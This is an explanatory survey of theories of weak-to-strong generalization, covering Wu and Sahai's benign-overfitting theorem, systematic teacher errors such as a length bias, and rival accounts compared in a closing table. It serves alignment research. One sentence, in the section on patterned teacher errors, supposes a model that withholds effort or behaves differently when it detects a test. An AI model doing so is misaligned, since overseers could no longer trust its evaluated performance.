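In the theorem's regime, a student weights each direction in proportion to its variance, whether or not the true label does. Suppose the label depends equally on two directions, one with variance 4 and the other with variance 1. The student gives the first four times as much weight as the second. Its learned direction is 31 degrees away from the true one, so it misclassifies 31/180 of new examples, or about 17%. More labels do not remove this error as long as u stays below q + r. The error does not arise if the label depends on a single direction, because there are no relative weights to learn.

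Wu and Sahai argue in an appendix that 1-sparse labels are essentially necessary for accuracy to approach 100%. Their calculation wrongly rules out labels that depend on two directions with equal variance, which become 1-sparse when the axes are rotated. The error arises because their formula for contamination omits the products between different directions. The true direction must still be one of the data's own principal directions. Wu and Sahai acknowledge that this is rare in practice, and expect real students to move from one intermediate level of accuracy to another.

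Wu and Sahai made their other assumptions mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. The features are Gaussian, although they think a somewhat wider class of distributions would work. The two levels of variance and the subset relation are about the simplest arrangement that meets the three aims, and Wu and Sahai expect more complicated ones to be laborious to analyze. Later papers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a condition for benign overfitting that is not tied to one data distribution. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a nonlinear student can also overfit benignly or harmfully, depending on how many pseudolabels it has relative to the dimension of the data and the strength of the signal.

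## What the theorem explains about language models, and what other theories explain

A language model is not a linear classifier, so the theorem is relevant to OpenAI's experiment only if finetuning resembles fitting a linear model. Wu and Sahai point to two settings where it does.

### From linear models to finetuning

The first is finetuning that barely changes the weights. A weight's gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as that weight changes. For small changes, the new output is roughly the old output plus the sum of each weight's change times its gradient. Suppose the old output is 0.2, and finetuning increases two weights, with gradients of 3 and −1, by 0.1 and 0.2. The new output is about 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3. The gradients act as the features of a linear model and the weight changes as its coefficients. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel approximation.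 A model with billions of weights has billions of such features, while finetuning datasets often have fewer than 100,000 examples, so the linear model is heavily overparameterized.

The second setting is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer without changing the rest of the model. A probe is exactly linear, but a single layer typically supplies only a few thousand features. Tens of thousands of pseudolabels would far outnumber those features, and in that case Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its teacher.

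Some experiments suggest that the linear picture also applies to whole models. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers finetuned all of Qwen-7B on labels from 28 smaller language models. Before finetuning, they used activations alone to compute how much of what each teacher could not learn was learnable from the student's main directions. This number correlated strongly with the student's later error, although computing it required some rough approximations and tuned settings. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo models. Only the later checkpoints beat their teachers, and success also correlated with the extent to which a model encoded concepts as linear directions. Both results fit the idea that the student's advantage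 comes from its pretrained features.

But fixed features cannot be the whole explanation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) points out that Burns and colleagues got better results by finetuning the entire model than by training a probe, and that they suspected finetuning makes the relevant concepts more prominent. Benign overfitting also cannot explain why the student's accuracy often peaked during the first pass through the data, because the student could not have memorized labels it had not yet seen.

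### When the teacher's errors follow a pattern

The theorem's most doubtful premise is that the teacher's errors are spread over thousands of directions to which the student gives little weight. Human errors may be quite different. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, whatever their quality, a strong model could learn that preference along with the task, since it surely represents length well.

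A small calculation in the theorem's model shows how much this matters. Suppose the teacher's score is 0.6 times the true feature plus 0.8 times length, both scaled to variance 1. By the arctangent formula, the teacher is right 70% of the time. The student multiplies each part of the score by the variance of that direction in its own features. If the true feature has variance 16 in the student's features, the student's accuracy depends on the variance of length as follows, ignoring contamination by chance.

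| Variance of length in the student's features | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 64 | 56% |

In the third row, the student is no better than its teacher. In the last row, it is much worse because it represents the raters' bias more strongly than what they were meant to judge.

More pseudolabels would not help the student. The weights stay proportional to variance only while labels are scarce, since no direction can contribute more than its full share of the teacher's score. Once the true feature has reached its share, further labels bring length closer to its own, and the student in the second row falls from 90% back toward 70%. Wu and Sahai conjecture something similar for a version of their model with a third, intermediate level of variance. If the teacher's errors fell there, they expect that a student with enough pseudolabels would learn to imitate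 its teacher. Weak-to-strong generalization could still occur with fewer labels, over a range that widens as the intermediate variance falls. They have not proved this, but Yao and colleagues prove a related bound for a nonlinear model, in which the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias.

The theorem also concerns accuracy on one fixed task, with new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Its student is a formula applied to labels, so it cannot withhold effort or behave differently when it detects a test. The theorem therefore does not apply to a model that might do either.

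### Students that cannot copy their teacher

Other theories explain the student's advantage differently, and several begin by denying that the student can copy its teacher at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study regression with squared error. Their student has a fixed set of functions to choose from, and picks the one closest to the teacher's. The set must be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members, and the true function must belong to it. Then

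student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement,

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof again uses the Pythagorean theorem. The student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For an unrestricted linear model, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality. In experiments, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the disagreement almost exactly. They suggest using this to choose among several teachers by taking the one with the smallest value of error minus disagreement.

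The inequality above assumes unlimited pseudolabels, so a student that can represent its teacher learns to reproduce it and gains nothing. Wu and Sahai's result is consistent with this because their student could represent its teacher but has too few pseudolabels to determine how the teacher labels new examples. On those examples the student is nearly always right and the teacher is nearly guessing, so they disagree almost half the time. A second version of the inequality allows for a finite number of pseudolabels but adds error terms that shrink only with the fourth root of that number, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. For an overparameterized student, these terms can outweigh the gain.

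Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead assume that a strong model gives similar answers to similar inputs. If a teacher mislabels one sarcastic film review but labels close paraphrases of it correctly, the student cannot fit the wrong label without getting the paraphrases wrong, so it follows the majority and labels the review correctly. This correction fails if the teacher misreads every paraphrase in the same way. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* criticizes this account for attributing all error correction to underfitting, which leaves out benign overfitting.

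### Why plain finetuning can fail

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas, each with its own linear rule. The student already contains the right rule but lacks information about which concept people want. The teacher uses the right concept, but with a distorted version of its rule.

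Plain finetuning then fits the teacher's labels while holding the student near its starting point. Without that restraint, the student's expected squared error is at least the teacher's squared bias. Holding the student closer to its starting point passes on less of the teacher's bias but keeps more of the original model's. No amount of restraint removes both biases, however many labels there are. The student may still improve on the teacher, but it cannot be near-perfect like the student in Wu and Sahai's theorem.

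Most of the difference comes from two assumptions. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the student has fully learned the teacher's rule, as happens when labels outnumber features. They also assume that inputs vary equally in every direction, so the student has no favored directions to help it separate the true signal from the teacher's distortion. In Wu and Sahai's setup, the inputs vary more in some directions than others, and the student has fewer labels than features. The choice of measure also matters, because squared error is a stricter test than classification accuracy.

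As a remedy, Somerstep and colleagues propose having the student rewrite the labels before training. In one test, they told Falcon-7B to answer questions like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answered in pirate speech but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, with some of Falcon's answers in its prompt as examples, kept the pirate voice and correctly named Paul Newman. By contrast, when they finetuned GPT-3.5 directly on Falcon's answers and asked it for rhymes with "instruct", it said in pirate speech that it would find some but gave none. The rewriting works because the student needs the weak labels only to recognize the concept and can supply the facts itself.

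### What a student copies and what it leaves behind

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* combines parts of these accounts in one condition. It divides a model's features into a principal part, whose behavior on the training data reflects its behavior on the whole population, and a remainder that mostly serves to memorize. The teacher's error is the part of the true labels that its principal features cannot express. The student carries over to new examples only the portion of this error that its own principal features can express. It may fit the rest exactly in training, but this does not affect its predictions on new examples. Overfitting is benign if the portion carried over is clearly smaller than the teacher's error and the student would be almost perfect if trained on true labels.

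In one example, each model has a single informative feature, and the quantity to predict, y, is Gaussian with variance 1. The student's feature is y itself. The teacher's feature is √0.6 y + √0.4 z, where z is independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. After training, the teacher predicts 0.6y + √0.24 z. Its error is −0.4y + √0.24 z, so its average squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student uses thousands of irrelevant features to memorize the z part on its training examples, but on new examples it predicts only 0.6y, with an average squared error of 0.16. This remaining error comes from predictions that are too close to zero, which would do no harm in a yes-or-no task. But if z were also one of the student's principal features, the student would copy the teacher's whole error, and its average squared error would be 0.40 too. The objection from systematic human errors therefore applies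 well beyond the bi-level ensemble.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* describes another way for a student to learn what its teacher cannot. Its data are artificial images made of patches, each containing an easy signal, a hard signal or noise. The teacher, a linear network, can use only the easy signals. When an image contains both kinds of signal, the teacher uses the easy one to label the image correctly, and the student, a nonlinear network, learns the hard one from the same image. The student can then classify images that have only hard signals, on which the teacher does no better than chance.

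Whether this works depends on the number of pseudolabels. In a simulation with a teacher that was right 85% of the time, a student with 75 pseudolabels fitted them all and did about as well as the teacher. With 2,000 it also fitted them all but clearly beat the teacher. With 20,000 it became almost perfect early in training, when its predictions still disagreed with the teacher's wrong labels, and then got worse as it learned to fit them. OpenAI's experiments showed a similar early peak. The proposed explanation is that once the student has fitted the correct labels, the wrong ones dominate further training. Simulations show this decline, but there is no proof of it. A test on modified images of handwritten digits also showed a rise and fall as the number of pseudolabels grew, from a loss of 1.4 points with 500 to a gain of 2.4 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 2,500, though results varied considerably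 between runs.

Awano and Suzuki also let the student's features change. Pretraining has already established that the direction their student needs lies among s directions, out of a much larger number d, and the student must find it using the teacher's supervision. About s^1.5 examples are enough. If d is a million and s is 1,000, that is roughly 32,000 examples, whereas a learner without this pretraining would need on the order of a million. The student also keeps what it learned about other tasks, some of which standard finetuning can erase. But the teacher's error limits how closely the student is guaranteed to find the direction. The theory therefore explains how a weak teacher can draw out what a student learned in pretraining better than it explains how the student surpasses that teacher.

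### Gains without better features

In some theories the student has no better features than the teacher and outperforms it because the teacher was badly trained. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study how fast the error falls as the teacher gets more true labels, using linear models on random features with a penalty on large coefficients. (The first author is Diyuan Wu, not Sahai's student David X. Wu.) They split the error into variance, which comes from noise in those labels, and bias, which remains even when the labels are clean.

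If variance dominates the teacher's error, a suitably tuned student can always improve on the teacher's rate, even when the teacher's error does not fall as true labels are added. For one choice of target and feature variances, the best possible error shrinks like n^(−2/3) with n true labels, so a thousand times as many true labels would make the student's error 100 times smaller while the teacher's stayed the same. With unlimited pseudolabels, the student achieves this only if it has fewer features than the teacher, because the shortage of features filters out the noise. Reducing bias is harder, because it requires a student with more features than the teacher and is impossible with unlimited pseudolabels. If the teacher was already optimally tuned, no student can improve the rate.

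Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, remove even the difference in tuning. Teacher and student have the same features and both use minimum-norm interpolation. The student can improve on the teacher only because the number of pseudolabels, m, is limited. With at least as many pseudolabels as features, the student reproduces the teacher exactly. With fewer, it keeps only the part of the teacher's coefficients that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its examples. On average, this preserves more of the coefficients in high-variance directions than in low-variance ones, where much of the teacher's noise is. If all variances were equal, signal and noise would shrink together and the student would gain nothing.

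In one simulation with 400 features, the teacher had 200 noisy true labels and the feature variances decayed as a power law with exponent 2.2. The student began to beat the teacher at about 38 pseudolabels, close to the predicted 34. Its advantage shrank to zero as the number of pseudolabels approached 400. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that a large study of distillation in language models, by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), likewise found that adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminates the student's advantage.

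These gains are consistent with Wu and Sahai's remark that a student with its teacher's features cannot bootstrap, because the two papers define success differently. Wu and Sahai consider only whether accuracy goes from chance to nearly perfect as the data grow, while Zeinalpour and Najafi count any reduction in squared error. A student that reduces its teacher's error by a tenth would therefore succeed only by Zeinalpour and Najafi's standard. The mechanism behind these gains also explains the narrow exception to Wu and Sahai's remark.

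### The accounts compared

In Wu and Sahai's view, their theorem, the work of Charikar et al. and Lang et al., and earlier research on self-distillation share the idea that successive rounds of training strengthen the true direction and shrink the false ones. The accounts differ mainly in how they explain what keeps the student from absorbing the teacher's errors.

| Account | Source of the student's advantage | Can the student copy the teacher? | Task |
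|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Sahai | The true direction is favored and the teacher's errors are not | Yes | Classification |
| Charikar and colleagues | The teacher's errors lie outside what the student can express | No | Regression |
| Lang and colleagues | Neighboring examples outvote wrong labels | Not without getting neighbors wrong | Classification |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Knowledge the student already has, drawn out by examples in a prompt | Yes, so plain finetuning falls short | Regression in theory, text generation in tests |
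| *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Principal features that express little of the teacher's error | On training data | Regression |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Hard signals that the teacher cannot read | On training data | Classification |
| Awano and Suzuki | Pretraining narrows the search for the right direction | Up to the teacher's precision | Regression (reward modeling) |
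| Wu and colleagues | Better tuning or a better-chosen number of features | Depends on tuning and size | Regression |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Too few pseudolabels to transmit all of the teacher's noise | Yes, given enough pseudolabels | Regression |
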